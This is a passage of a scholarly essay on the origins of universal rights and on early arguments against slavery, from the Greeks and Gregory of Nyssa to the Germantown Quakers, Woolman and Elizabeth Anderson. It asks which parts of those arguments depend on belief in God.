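Even historians who set aside whether religion is true disagree by about eight centuries over when universal rights began. In *The Idea of Natural Rights* (1997), Brian Tierney found an early form of them among twelfth-century church lawyers. These lawyers were writing commentaries on a great collection of church law and had to explain what it meant by natural *ius*, a Latin word for what is lawful or just. Some of them began to use *ius* for a power or freedom that belongs to a person. When they discussed whether a starving man who takes bread is a thief, several concluded that he is only using his own right. Some also thought that a poor man could ask the bishop to make a rich man give him what he needed.

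Wolterstorff goes back further, to a sermon on the parable of Lazarus and the rich man that the Greek preacher John Chrysostom gave in Antioch in 388 or 389. Chrysostom told the congregation that the rich who do not share with the poor are stealing from them. People can only be robbed of things they have a claim to, so Wolterstorff thinks Chrysostom recognised the rights of the poor before anyone had a theory of rights. Johnston would give more of the credit to the Stoics and Roman law.

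Like a universal right, the starving man's right belongs to anyone in his position, and he does not have to earn it. But the same collection of church law also contained rules about slaves who belonged to churches, so a lawyer could hold both that a starving man had a right to bread and that a church could own slaves.

Lynn Hunt, in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), dates the decisive change to the eighteenth century and attributes it partly to novels. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) consists mostly of the letters of a young servant whose master is trying to seduce her. With no narrator, readers seem to have direct access to Pamela's thoughts, and men and women who would hardly have noticed a servant in their own houses wept over her. Rousseau's *Julie* (1761) had a similar effect. Hunt thinks such books taught people to imagine that strangers of every rank had feelings like theirs, and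 that this made equal rights believable. She connects the change with a new disgust at torture. When a court in Toulouse had the Protestant merchant Jean Calas tortured and broken on the wheel in 1762, Voltaire at first protested only against the religious bigotry behind the verdict, but a few years later he was attacking torture itself.

The timing is suggestive, but novels alone cannot explain much. Thomas Jefferson thought reading the sentimental novelist Laurence Sterne was one of the best ways to learn morality, yet he owned hundreds of slaves during his life. Most people in France could not read a long novel, and many people in Britain who could read one saw no need for a declaration of rights.

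Hunt's account of events after 1789 is more relevant to whether stated principles matter. Once the French Assembly had declared that men are born equal in rights, its members had to decide whether this included Protestants. Someone then raised the case of actors and executioners, whom law or custom had kept out of public life, and later the case of Jews. Protestants gained political rights within months, and all French Jews gained citizenship in 1791. In 1794 the revolutionary government abolished slavery in the colonies, though Napoleon later restored it. Reading had led few people to sympathize with executioners, who benefited because the deputies had adopted a general statement and could not easily say why it excluded them. Women also asked why it excluded them, but without success, so the general statement did not settle every case to which it applied.

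Moyn argues in *The Last Utopia* (2010) that the revolutionaries' rights belong to a different history from today's human rights. The revolutionaries wanted rights for citizens and set up nation-states to provide them, while human rights are supposed to protect individuals *against* their states, wherever they live. Moyn denies that human rights became a popular cause in the 1940s, when the United Nations adopted its Universal Declaration. In *Christian Human Rights* (2015), he traces much of that decade's talk of human dignity to conservative Christians such as Pope Pius XII, and argues that few others paid attention. People fighting colonial rule mostly demanded independence. He dates the breakthrough to about 1977, when President Jimmy Carter made human rights part of American foreign policy and Amnesty International won the Nobel Peace Prize. By then, many people had lost faith in socialism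 and national liberation, and human rights offered them a more modest hope. The movement might never have caught on if those causes had gone better.

Other historians think this date is too late. Steven Jensen, in *The Making of International Human Rights* (2016), shows that Jamaica, Ghana and other newly independent countries pressed for human rights at the United Nations in the 1960s and helped produce the 1965 convention against racial discrimination.

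Much of the disagreement comes from dating different things. Tierney is dating a legal idea that a few hundred scholars understood, and Moyn is dating a mass movement, so they could both be right. The long history makes any single event look less important. If Richardson had never written *Pamela*, people could still have found parts of the idea in Locke or in church law. But the church lawyers studied Roman law and the Church Fathers, and later theorists of natural rights drew on the lawyers, so these were not independent discoveries. Without that whole chain of influence, Europe might not have had the idea of universal rights at all.

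### Doing without a foundation

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre drew a much more drastic conclusion from the history, that human rights do not exist. In *After Virtue* (1981), he claimed that before about 1400 no language had an expression that correctly translates as "a right". He recognised that people might still have had rights without knowing it, so he also argued that every attempt to give good reasons for believing in them had failed. He therefore considered belief in human rights "one with belief in witches and in unicorns".

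MacIntyre also thought that Gewirth had misunderstood what claiming a right involves. He argued that a person can claim a right only where people already share rules that give such claims a meaning, just as a person can cash a cheque only where there are banks and money. Some societies lack these rules, and an agent's need for freedom does not create them.

Tierney's evidence counts against MacIntyre's date, and the comparison with witches is misleading. People believed in witches partly to explain why cows died and crops failed, and they lost a reason for the belief when they found better explanations. Nobody believes in a right against torture because it explains an event. A supporter of rights who cannot prove that they exist is in the same position as someone who cannot prove that cruelty is bad, and few people would compare believing that cruelty is bad to believing in unicorns. But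 MacIntyre's point about cheques is good, and it supports the view that rights are an inheritance. If claims of right need a shared practice, people who had forgotten it would have to rebuild it together, and one clear-thinking person could not do it for them.

The Immanent Frame's *Must secular rights fail?* draws on MacIntyre to attack a popular compromise, in which people agree on a list of rights but keep their own reasons for it. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain hoped for something like this because he believed that everyone has some natural knowledge of God's law. Without that belief, the essay argues, there is no reason to expect agreement.

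The American philosopher Richard Rorty agreed that rights had no foundation but did not see this as a problem. His "Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality" (1993) begins with the war in Bosnia, where Serb killers did not think they were violating human rights because they did not regard their Muslim victims as fully human. Rorty thought it was useless for philosophers to tell them that Muslims are rational beings too, because the killers knew that their victims could talk and reason and did not care. He thought that people become decent when they are safe enough to think about others and when they hear stories about what it is like to be someone else, far from home and despised by strangers. In his view, rights had spread in this way, and people should stop looking for a deeper foundation. In a passage quoted in Commonweal, he recommended that Westerners simply describe what happened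 to their societies after they stopped holding slaves and began educating women, and tell others that they "might like the results".

Perry finds this frightening. Rorty had written that when the secret police come, no one can truthfully tell the torturers that they are betraying something within themselves. For Perry, Auschwitz violated the moral order of the world, and a theory on which it only offended Western feelings misses what was wrong with it. Wolterstorff has the same complaint, and First Things' *Righting Wrongs and Wronging Rights* reports that he was unwilling to rest rights on "sad and sentimental stories". A foundation for rights would not stop the torturers either, but Perry is asking what makes the torture wrong, and Rorty's observation about what changes people's minds does not answer that question.

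The Serb nationalists in Rorty's own example told one another sad stories too, about the Serbs whom Croatian fascists murdered in the Second World War and about a medieval defeat by the Ottomans. These stories increased their sympathy for Serbs and their hatred of Muslims. Storytelling widens sympathy only if people also hear stories about those outside their group, and someone has to think those stories are worth telling. The principle that everyone counts is a reason to tell them. Rorty may be right that stories persuade more people than arguments do, but he still needs the principle to work out which stories are missing.

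### What a history can do for a value

Suppose a new employee at a warehouse thinks the rule against working there alone at night is a nuisance. Then a colleague tells her that the company adopted it after a cleaner fell from a ladder one night and died before anyone found him. The company might never have adopted the rule if the cleaner had stepped down more carefully, but the story makes her respect it more because it shows her the danger the rule guards against. If she had heard instead that a manager invented the rule so that employees could spy on each other, she would have trusted it less.

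A contingent history can therefore strengthen a belief, weaken it, or leave it as it was. As with the genetic fallacy, much depends on whether the events that produced the belief had anything to do with its truth. Nietzsche wrote in *The Gay Science* that even if a morality grew out of an error, discovering this would have no bearing on the question of its value. In his review of Waldron, Moyn similarly calls basic equality a historical outcome that began as a religious view, and denies that this makes it a fiction or gives anyone a reason to abandon it. He adds that if people have to decide whether to treat one another as equals, they could also decide not to.

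In *The Sacredness of the Person* (2013), the German sociologist Hans Joas offers an "affirmative genealogy" of human rights, a history meant to strengthen people's commitment to them. He rejects both Kant's view that reason could establish our deepest values without history and Nietzsche's view that learning their history would weaken our commitment to them. Joas thinks people rarely acquire such values from arguments. They experience or witness something that immediately and overwhelmingly seems good or evil, and afterwards they look for words and laws to express what they felt.

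Joas thinks the human person gradually became sacred in this way. He takes the idea from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who defended the Jewish officer Alfred Dreyfus against a false charge of treason in the 1890s and argued that respect for the individual had become the religion of modern society. "Sacred" here describes how intensely people feel, so an atheist can find a person as sacred as a believer does. In 1757, the French authorities had Robert-François Damiens torn apart by horses for wounding the king with a small knife. Of the two men, they regarded only the king as sacred. As people came to see everyone as sacred, even a murderer, they could no longer bear to watch such punishments.

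Someone who knows what Damiens suffered, or what happened on slave ships, has a better grasp of why people wanted rights than someone who has only read the list. Joas's approach explains this, while Wolterstorff and Rorty both leave it out. People can learn the reasons for rights from their history, as the warehouse worker learned the reason for the rule from the story of the cleaner.

But people have also treated nations and races as sacred, with equal intensity, as Joas knows. After the American Civil War, white Southerners told their children stories of gallant generals and faithful slaves, which strengthened the children's loyalty to the old order. That was an affirmative genealogy too. It worked only because former slaves weren't telling it, and anyone who listened to them would have learned that much of it was false. The history of rights holds up better when the victims tell it. But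 a listener who thinks a former slave's account counts for as much as a general's has already accepted much of the principle of equal rights. Joas's history can give people who half believe in that principle reasons to believe in it more firmly, but Marcus would have to be persuaded some other way.

The people in the forgetting experiment would lose these histories along with the principle, since the records of one contain the other. If Joas is right about how such values form, thinking hard about their feelings might not be enough to recover the principle. They might first have to live through new cruelties and see them as wrongs against the victims, rather than as justice, as the crowd that came to watch Damiens die saw his execution.

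## What the earliest arguments against slavery said

Some Greeks of the fourth century BC thought slavery was unjust. The best evidence for this is in *Politics*, where Aristotle reported their view, though he disagreed with it. They held that masters and slaves differ only by law, not by nature, so slavery interferes with nature and is wrong. In his account, they did not mention the gods. They combined a factual claim, that nature makes nobody a slave, with a moral claim, that law and force do not by themselves entitle one person to own another. Later arguments against slavery usually add claims about God. Separating the three kinds of claim makes it easier to see what would remain of each argument without religion.

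### Aristotle's natural slaves

Aristotle's own defence of slavery also has a moral part and a factual part. He thought the better should rule the worse, as the soul rules the body, because both gain from it. He also thought some people can follow other people's reasoning but cannot reason for themselves. He considered these people slaves by nature and thought it was good for them to have a master. *Rethinking Natural Slavery in Aristotle* argues that he regarded them as genuine human beings with a deficiency in reason. If so, he did not think being human gave anyone a claim to be free.

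Aristotle had trouble saying who the natural slaves were. He wrote that nature intends to give slaves strong bodies and free people upright ones, but that the opposite often happens, and that good parents do not always have good children. He also accepted part of his opponents' case against the custom that captives belonged to the victors. The victors might have started the war unjustly, and people of the highest rank might be captured and sold. Greeks avoided this difficulty by refusing to call other Greeks slaves.

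A reader could therefore accept Aristotle's moral premise and still reject most actual slavery by noticing that slaves reasoned as well as their owners. Pasion, for example, had begun as a slave and gone on to run one of the largest banks in Athens. But Aristotle could treat such a man as an exception, and his theory survived for two thousand years.

The orator Alcidamas, an older contemporary, took the opposite view: "God set all people free; nature has made no one a slave." Gagarin and Woodruff's *Alcidamas* (1995) records that this sentence survives only because an ancient commentator on Aristotle's *Rhetoric* copied it out. It probably comes from a speech defending the Messenians, Greeks whom the Spartans had kept in serfdom for centuries. Alcidamas could have said only that Greeks should not enslave Greeks, but his words cover everyone. Nobody knows whether he meant to include the foreign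 slaves in Athens. The claim about nature would have served his purpose just as well without the mention of God.

### The Essenes

Philo of Alexandria, a Jewish philosopher of the early first century AD, described people who seem to have lived by such a principle. In a passage presented in *Judean, Persian, and Indian wisdom* (Harland, 2022), Philo says that the Essenes, a Jewish sect of more than four thousand, kept no slaves and exchanged services with one another. He says they called slave owners unjust for violating equality, and impious because nature had borne and raised all human beings like a mother and made them brothers, until greed turned them into enemies. Gaetano (2025) pairs this passage with one about the Therapeutae, Jewish ascetics who thought owning servants was entirely against nature and were served by free volunteers at their sacred banquet.

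The Essenes' argument against slavery, as Philo describes it, appeals to equality and kinship as well as to God. Without God, the charge of impiety disappears, but the other two appeals remain. Kinship alone would not be enough, since people have often treated their relatives badly. But the Essenes also believed in a law of equality, which is already close to the conclusion that slavery is wrong.

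It is hard to know how much of this is Philo's own philosophy, and Gaetano notes that scholars debate his accuracy. The Damascus Document, a rule book that many scholars connect with the Essenes or a related group, forbids members to sell their slaves to Gentiles, which suggests that some members had slaves. In another work, Philo lists slaves with houses and cattle among the things Essenes gave up because they held all property in common. An Essene might therefore have given up his slaves simply because he was giving up his property. Ramelli, in *Social Justice and the Legitimacy of Slavery*, finds that ancient condemnations of slavery came especially from ascetics, who, she argues, linked renouncing possessions with justice, so the Essenes may have had both motives.

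Philo admired the Essenes, but elsewhere he defended the biblical permission to buy foreign slaves on the ground that households need servants. The Essenes' idea of equality also had limits. Philo says they refused to marry because wives are selfish and jealous.

### Gregory of Nyssa

Around 380, Gregory, bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, was preaching through Ecclesiastes when he came to a verse in which the speaker, traditionally King Solomon, boasts of buying slaves. Pearse's *A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery* gives Gregory's whole passage on the verse in translation.

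Gregory first argues that all things are God's slaves, so anyone who claims to own a person is taking God's property. He also argues that God made human nature free, so a slave owner tries to "legislate in competition with God". He points out that in Genesis, God gives human beings authority over fish, birds and cattle, but not over one another.

Next, Gregory argues that even the whole world would not be enough to buy a human being. He asks, "What price did you put on rationality?" and how many small coins the likeness of God is worth. He adds that God made each human being ruler of the earth, so an auctioneer who sells a person must also be selling the land, the islands and the sea. Even God would not enslave people, Gregory says, because freedom is one of God's gifts and God does not take them back.

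Gregory then turns to the contract of sale and asks what would make one man the other's owner if worms ate the paper or water washed out the ink. He argues that owning a slave has not made the master healthier, longer-lived or more virtuous. Master and slave breathe the same air, see the same sun, feel the same pains and pleasures, and have their guts arranged in the same way. Both become dust after death, and Gregory says both will face the same judgment, with the same heaven and hell.

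An unbeliever can accept nearly everything in the part of Gregory's argument about contracts and bodies. However, an ox also breathes, eats, suffers and dies, and Gregory thought people were entitled to own oxen. The owner has no reason to feel superior, since his body is like the slave's, but that likeness doesn't explain why a human being may not be property. Gregory's explanation is that human beings are free and rational, and that these qualities make them like God. Without God, the explanation depends on freedom and rationality alone, which is very close to Kant's claim that rational beings have a dignity and not a price.

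Scholars disagree about whether Gregory wanted slavery to end. *The 'Whole Humanity'* (Hart, 2001) calls the passage the fiercest condemnation of slavery in any surviving ancient text, but adds that nobody raised the question of abolition in an economy that people could hardly imagine without slaves. *Slavery as a Foil* (Huffmaster, 2019) argues that Gregory used slavery mainly to illustrate human pride. It says he discussed slavery because the verse mentions it, went on to attack gold, moneylending, music and wine, and never told his listeners to free anyone. *Mirrors of Death, Images of God* (Breedlove and Fogleman, 2024) cites two other scholars who similarly think Gregory was more troubled by the owner's vanity than by the slave's suffering, but argues that this view underplays what he says about the slave's freedom. It reads Gregory as saying that the owner denies both the slave's likeness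 to God and his own weakness and mortality.

Gregory did not demand an end to slavery, so he was not an abolitionist in the usual sense. But he attacked ownership itself, not just cruel owners, and a listener who believed him could hardly have gone on owning slaves with a clear conscience. A commenter on Pearse's post made this point against Pearse, who had denied that the sermon was abolitionist.

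Christians in the fourth century therefore had access to the principle that no one may own another person, but no movement against slavery followed. Gregory's older brother Basil, also a bishop, thought slavery could benefit slaves. Augustine, the most influential theologian of the Latin church, explained slavery as a punishment for sin. Both men knew that Genesis says God made human beings in his image. Gregory based his argument on that doctrine, but other believers could accept it without drawing his conclusion.

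### Las Casas learns about the trade

In 1514 the Spanish priest Bartolomé de las Casas, who held a grant of Indian labourers in Cuba, was preparing a sermon when he read in the biblical book of Sirach that whoever takes a poor man's living commits murder. He gave up the grant and spent the next fifty years defending the Indians. In a debate at Valladolid in 1550 and 1551, his opponent, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, used Aristotle to argue that Indians were slaves by nature. Las Casas answered partly with facts about their cities, laws and crafts. He also argued that human beings who could not reason must be rare, because God would not have made whole nations of them. Unlike the facts, which anyone can check, this argument depends on trust in God.

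Las Casas held that all the peoples of the world are human and rational. Yet in his early campaigns he had proposed bringing black slaves to the Caribbean so that the Indians could go free. He assumed that the Africans had been lawfully captured in just wars. Later he learned from Portuguese chronicles how traders really obtained them, and concluded that Africans had the same claim as Indians. Gaetano (2020) quotes an account of his regret, in which he was not certain that ignorance and good intentions would excuse him before God.

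His case supports the idea that better information can lead someone to extend a principle to new people. Once he knew the facts, he needed no new moral argument. But he already had a general principle to extend, and Marcus did not. Even so, he took decades to look into where the slaves came from.

### Jaca, Moirans and the burden of proof

In 1681, two Capuchin friars, Francisco José de Jaca from Spain and Epifanio de Moirans from Franche-Comté, met in Havana after the authorities had expelled them from the South American mainland. Sunshine (2010) writes in *Siervos libres* that they preached against slavery and refused absolution to slave owners and their wives. The authorities arrested them and sent them to Spain. Jaca had set out his case in a long letter to the king, and Moirans wrote a treatise while under arrest.

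Montes D'Oca (2015), in *Two Capuchins Friars in Defense of African Slaves' Liberty*, explains that the two friars did not reject every form of slavery. They accepted the standard doctrine that a captor in a just war could enslave a prisoner he might otherwise have killed, but argued that African slaves were not such prisoners. Moirans applied the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas's three conditions for a just war: a lawful authority, a just cause and a right intention. He argued that Europeans had no just cause, because Africans had done them no injury, and that their only intention was greed.

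The friars said the same about wars between Africans, but they relied partly on the claim that the people concerned had no real rulers and were too barbarous to look for a just cause. This was ignorant, and it would have been a poor argument in Kongo or Ndongo, which had kings and sent ambassadors. Their better evidence was that European buyers encouraged the wars, and that even the merchants and sailors admitted the trade involved theft and fraud.

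Defenders of the trade usually answered that a buyer in America could not know how a particular slave had lost his freedom. They cited a legal rule that, in cases of doubt, the possessor has the stronger position. The Jesuit Luis de Molina took the master to be the possessor. Jaca argued that it was the slave, since a person possesses his own liberty before anyone buys him. If nobody can prove that a slave lost his freedom lawfully, the owner must let him go. Buyers could not plead ignorance either, because everyone knew that freedom must not be stolen and what the trade was like.

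Moirans also attacked the theory that poor people could sell themselves or their children, asking whether Molina would have let his own father sell him. He argued that slavery is a kind of civil death, so only the danger of real death could justify it. He added that a man who sells himself gains nothing, because his master will own the money too, and that a Christian who meets a starving family should feed them rather than bargain with them.

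He concluded that no one could buy or sell any African, and that every owner had to free his slaves, pay them for their work and compensate them. He took this duty of repayment from Aquinas, who had taught that people must restore what they have wrongly taken (Montes D'Oca, 2025, *La doctrina de santo Tomás de Aquino sobre la restitución*).

The two friars asked far more of slave owners than Gregory did, though their principle was weaker. They argued that nobody may take away a person's freedom without proof of a lawful reason, but never that no person could own another. Their demands went further because such proof was generally missing in the Atlantic trade. Almost none of this argument depends on God. Religion added the threat of damnation and the duty of charity. It also gave the friars the confessional, where they could press owners one at a time, and gave their opponents a church hierarchy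 that could silence the friars.

### Mendonça at Rome

Lourenço da Silva de Mendonça belonged to the royal family of Ndongo, in what is now Angola. The Portuguese defeated his uncle, the king, in 1671 and exiled the family to Brazil and later Portugal. In 1684 he took a complaint against Atlantic slavery to the pope. Unifesp's *Lourenço da Silva Mendonça* describes him as the legal representative of black Catholic brotherhoods in Lisbon, Castile and Brazil. Enslaved and free black Christians organised worship and helped one another through these brotherhoods.

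*No Brazil without Angola*, in the London Review of Books, discusses a recent book in which the historian José Lingna Nafafé argues that Mendonça demanded the complete legal abolition of Atlantic slavery. Richard Gray, who studied the case earlier, thought Mendonça's main target was the perpetual slavery of baptised black people. A complaint on behalf of fellow Christians is narrower than a claim about everyone. But Mendonça said the trade broke human law as well as divine law, and Nafafé argues that he also spoke for Indigenous Americans and for Jews who had been forced to convert. On Nafafé's reading, Mendonça made a universal demand a century before the famous British campaigns.

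Papal bulls of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries had permitted the enslavement of Africans, so it made sense to ask a pope to forbid it. History Today's *The Kongo Kingdom and the Papacy* reports that on 20 March 1686 the Holy Office, which judged questions of doctrine, condemned the worst abuses of the trade. Rigorous enforcement would have had a drastic effect, according to History Today's *The Vatican and the Atlantic Slave Trade* (1981), but the trade kept growing. Mendonça's religion gave him an organisation to represent and a court to appeal to, although that court had only moral authority and could not control Portuguese ships.

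### Germantown, 1688

Four Quakers in Germantown, now part of Philadelphia, signed a protest against slavery on 18 April 1688, the date given in the National Park Service's *Germantown Friends' First Protest Against Slavery, 1688*. The protest itself is dated "18 of the 2 month, 1688", which people often mistake for 18 February. The Legal Genealogist's *When we get it wrong* (2020) explains that the second month was April because the English year then began on 25 March.

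The signers were Dutch and German immigrants, and many people in their community had been Mennonites, according to Empire and American Religion's *Germantown Protest*. They had come to Pennsylvania for religious freedom and found English Quakers owning Africans. In *A Minute Against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting, 1688* (Pastorius, Henderich and colleagues, in modern spelling), they begin by asking whether any reader would like to be a slave for life. They remind readers how passengers at sea fear that a strange ship might be Turkish and that they might be carried off and sold. They then cite "a saying" that people should treat everyone, of whatever descent or colour, as they want to be treated themselves.

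The protest adds that most of the Africans had come against their will, that traders had stolen many of them, and that owners separated husbands from wives and sold children away from their parents. The signers used these facts to draw conclusions their neighbours could hardly dispute. Quakers thought theft was wrong, so they should not buy stolen people. They condemned adultery, so they should not give one man's wife to another. They wanted liberty of conscience, so they should grant liberty of the body too, except to criminals. The signers also warned that slavery was giving Pennsylvania a bad name in Europe. Even though Quakers rejected war, the signers asked whether the slaves did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as their masters had to keep them enslaved.

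The argument from theft needs no religion, but it depends on the facts about the trade. It would not help a slave if his owner could show that a court had lawfully condemned the slave's mother to slavery. The golden rule covers this case too, because nobody would want to be that slave. Pastorius and colleagues quoted the rule without mentioning Jesus, and an atheist can follow it. But an atheist can also refuse to, as Marcus could. The Quakers of Pennsylvania could not openly refuse, because they had already accepted the rule as Christ's command. Their religion gave them the impartial starting point that consistency alone did not give Marcus.

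Even so, the Quaker meetings put off the decision. *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery* includes their replies. The local meeting found the matter "so weighty" that it passed the petition to the quarterly meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting. The yearly meeting thought it improper to give a judgment because the question affected so many other places, and none of the three meetings answered the petition's argument.

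The paper was then forgotten until 1844, according to the National Park Service's *Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*. By then Quakers had long since banned slaveholding, without access to their first protest against it. This resembles the forgetting experiment only a little, because Quakers had lost the document but still had the golden rule and members who regularly reminded them of it.

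### Two Boston judges and one Bible

Samuel Sewall, a Massachusetts judge, published *The Selling of Joseph* in 1700. Teaching American History's *335 Year-Old Antislavery Arguments* calls it the first antislavery pamphlet in North America, though a breakaway group of Quakers led by George Keith had printed one in 1693. Sewall argued that all people are children of Adam and have an equal right to liberty. He cited the book of Exodus, which sets death as the punishment for stealing and selling a man, and argued that Joseph's brothers had no right to sell him for twenty pieces of silver.

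Several of his arguments do not depend on the Bible. He wrote that liberty is second in value only to life, and that no sum of money can equal it. When opponents said that Africans were prisoners of war, he replied that every war is unjust on one side, and that an unlawful war cannot make lawful captives. Others said that slavery did Africans good by bringing them to Christianity, and he answered that people must not do evil so that good may come of it.

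Sewall had his own prejudices. He thought Africans could never mix with the English in New England, and he preferred to bring in white servants. Teaching American History suggests that this weakened his case, because he concentrated on stopping the import of slaves and did not press for complete abolition.

John Saffin, another Boston judge and merchant, replied in 1701. He had promised to free a slave called Adam after seven years and then refused, and Adam was suing him for his freedom, which he won in 1703. Saffin pointed out that Abraham had owned slaves, and that Leviticus 25 allowed the Israelites to buy foreigners as slaves and let their children inherit them. He denied that all people have an equal right to liberty, arguing that God had placed them in different ranks. If nobody could be above anybody else, he said, there could be no kings or masters. He finished with a poem that called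 black people cowardly, cruel and deceitful.

Saffin had a strong case based on the biblical text alone. Leviticus permits permanent slavery for foreigners, and the New Testament tells slaves to obey their masters. Other defenders cited Noah's curse on his grandson Canaan and claimed, with no support from the passage, that black people were Canaan's descendants. Opponents of slavery mostly relied on broad statements, such as the golden rule or the creation of all people in God's image, and held that these outweighed specific permissions. Believers had to decide which kind of text should take priority, and the Bible contains no rule for that.

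Defenders of slavery could even accept the golden rule. Raymund Harris, a Jesuit in Liverpool whom the city rewarded for his work, argued in 1788 that the rule only required a master to treat his slaves as he would want to be treated if he were a slave. After all, a judge need not release a thief just because he would want to go free in the thief's place. The Germantown signers had made an exception for criminals for much the same reason. The comparison fails because the slave, unlike the thief, has done nothing to deserve losing his freedom. But the golden rule does not mention what anyone deserves, so a person has to bring that idea to it.

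Most churches sided with Saffin in practice. Cotton Mather, the leading minister in Boston, told masters to treat their slaves well and teach them Christianity. The Church of England's missionary society owned a sugar plantation in Barbados, where its managers branded slaves with the word "Society". Kellerman concludes in *All Oppression Shall Cease* that no single teaching consistently guided the Catholic Church's decisions about slavery. He also rejects the common excuse that people "back then" did not know slavery was wrong, and Gregory, Moirans and the Germantown Quakers are good evidence against it.

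### Critics who did not rely on God

The French jurist Jean Bodin criticised slavery in 1576, largely on the basis of history. He observed that slaveholding states had suffered one revolt after another and that unlimited power had made masters cruel. He also rejected the argument that captors show mercy by enslaving prisoners instead of killing them, answering that pirates could claim the same kind of mercy.

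Montesquieu, another French jurist, argued against three legal grounds for slavery in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). A captor has no right to kill a prisoner once the danger is over, so he cannot claim to be sparing the prisoner's life by enslaving him. A free man cannot sell himself, because a sale requires a price, and everything a slave has belongs to his master. If he cannot sell himself, he certainly cannot sell his unborn children.

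Moirans had made the same argument about the price sixty-six years earlier, while in custody. His manuscript lay in a Spanish archive, and Montesquieu is very unlikely to have known of it. The Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson also made Jaca's point about the burden of proof. In a book published in 1755, he wrote that "each man is the original proprietor of his own liberty", so whoever takes it by force must prove that the man has lost it. Five years later, the Scottish lawyer George Wallace argued that human beings are not things anyone can buy or sell, so every sale of a slave is void. Gregory had made the same argument about price, but Wallace did not appeal to the image of God.

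These repetitions are some of the best evidence that people can rediscover arguments against slavery. Friars and philosophers with quite different beliefs found the same weaknesses in the same legal theory. But they all knew that theory, which came from Roman law, and all had grown up among Christians. This shared background, as well as human emotions and a grasp of the facts, may explain why they agreed.

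Critics who argued without appealing to God were no more reliable than believers. Montesquieu mocked people who excused slavery because sugar would otherwise cost too much, or because Africans had flat noses. But he also thought slavery had some basis in reason in countries so hot that only fear of punishment would make people work. Hume criticised the cruelty of Roman slavery, but also wrote in a notorious footnote that he suspected black people were naturally inferior to whites. Defenders of slavery soon used the footnote.

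### Lay, Woolman and Benezet

After the Germantown protest, Quakers moved slowly against slavery. In 1696, Cadwalader Morgan, a Quaker minister in Pennsylvania, considered buying a slave so he would have more time to attend meetings. Mueller's *Protest, 1688* quotes his worry that a bad slave might run away or attack a woman in the house. He waited for God's guidance and felt that he "had no freedom" to buy anyone. His motive was religious and had little to do with the slave's rights. That year the yearly meeting advised members not to encourage further imports of slaves, but it did not forbid the imports.

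Benjamin Lay was a former sailor who had kept a shop in Barbados and seen slaves starve there. He lived in a cave outside Philadelphia and refused to use anything that slaves had made. His 1737 book called slaveholding Quakers apostates and compared slavery to the beast in Revelation. In 1738 he brought a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice to the Quakers' yearly meeting. He told the slaveholders that they might as well stab their slaves through the heart, and ran a sword through the book, splashing juice on people nearby. The Quakers had already begun to cut their ties with him.

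Lay's written arguments depend heavily on God and the devil. But an early biographer says that he once kept a neighbour's child at his home for a day. When the frantic parents came looking, he told them to think of the parents whose daughter they held as a slave. This applied the golden rule by making them experience what the girl's parents felt, and it needed no theology.

John Woolman, a New Jersey shopkeeper and tailor, was gentler and had more success. As a young clerk, he wrote a bill of sale for a black woman because his employer told him to, but he felt so uneasy that he told his employer and the buyer he thought slavery inconsistent with Christianity. He later travelled to reason with slaveholding families, and insisted on paying the slaves who served him. In his essays of 1754 and 1762, he wrote that all nations are of one blood and that love of one's own children can make a person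 unjust to other people's.

Woolman also explained why decent people did not notice the injustice. Whites saw black people wearing ragged clothes, doing dirty work and being called slaves, and gradually came to think of them as naturally inferior. He thought that once people had connected slavery with one colour and liberty with another, the false idea was hard to get rid of. Walden calls such habits of thought schemas. Woolman's explanation is psychological and does not depend on God, though his willingness to spend thirty years acting on it probably did.

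Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher from a French Protestant family, mainly supplied facts. He collected travellers' reports about West Africa, many by men involved in the slave trade, and published them in 1762 and 1771. The reports described well-farmed land, orderly governments and wars that European buyers had encouraged. This evidence answered the theory of just captives better than Moirans had been able to. Benezet had also taught black children for years, and he reported that their abilities varied just as white children's did. In the same books he quoted Montesquieu, Hutcheson and Wallace alongside the Bible, so that a reader who rejected one kind of argument might accept another.

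Because the Quakers were organised, these arguments then had an effect that Gregory's sermon never had. In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting decided that members who bought or sold slaves could not take part in its business, and it sent Woolman and others to visit slaveholders at home. Many Quakers believed that the war then devastating the frontier was God's punishment, which made them more willing to reform. In 1774 the meeting agreed to expel members who traded in slaves, and in 1776, 88 years after the Germantown protest, it told local meetings to expel anyone who still refused to free their slaves. Local committees kept lists of owners and visited them year after year. Some owners freed their slaves because Woolman or Benezet had convinced them, and others because they did not want to lose their standing among their neighbours.

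## What turned opinion and law against slavery

The Quakers could expel members who kept slaves, but only governments could free the slaves of everyone else. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to end the slave trade, in which British ships carried tens of thousands of Africans across the Atlantic every year. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire. The 1833 act freed about 800,000 people, though most had to work unpaid for their former owners until 1838. The main arguments against slavery were already old when the committee met. Historians and philosophers disagree about whether those arguments did much to bring about the new laws, or whether money, national pride and the slaves' own revolts did more.

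### Anderson's case against abstract principles

In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that general principles did little to change slaveholders' minds in the United States. Abolitionists appealed to the golden rule and to all people's equality before God, but slaveholders accepted both. They could answer that equality before God concerns the next life and that the golden rule, as Raymund Harris had argued in Liverpool, requires only good treatment. Neither side could use the principle to prove that the other was applying it wrongly.

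Anderson blames unaccountable power. People who can make others obey easily confuse what they want with what is right, and nobody is in a position to correct them. Even opponents of slavery made this mistake. The French philosopher Condorcet believed that slavery violated universal human rights, but he wanted emancipation to take decades because he imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and ruin the colonies. In the podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), Anderson points out that Condorcet applied the same principle to women but wanted their equal rights recognised at once.

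Anderson thinks moral inquiry needs safeguards against bias, just as medical researchers use blind trials because hope can distort their judgment. The most important safeguard is what she calls contention, in which people protest against rules others have imposed on them and disrupt how those rules work. Slaves did this by breaking tools, leaving plantations without a pass and running away. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North, but slaves kept escaping northwards, and free workers did not move south in large numbers to become slaves. Anderson thinks moral rules have to be ones that everybody could accept, so she counts every escape as evidence against slavery.

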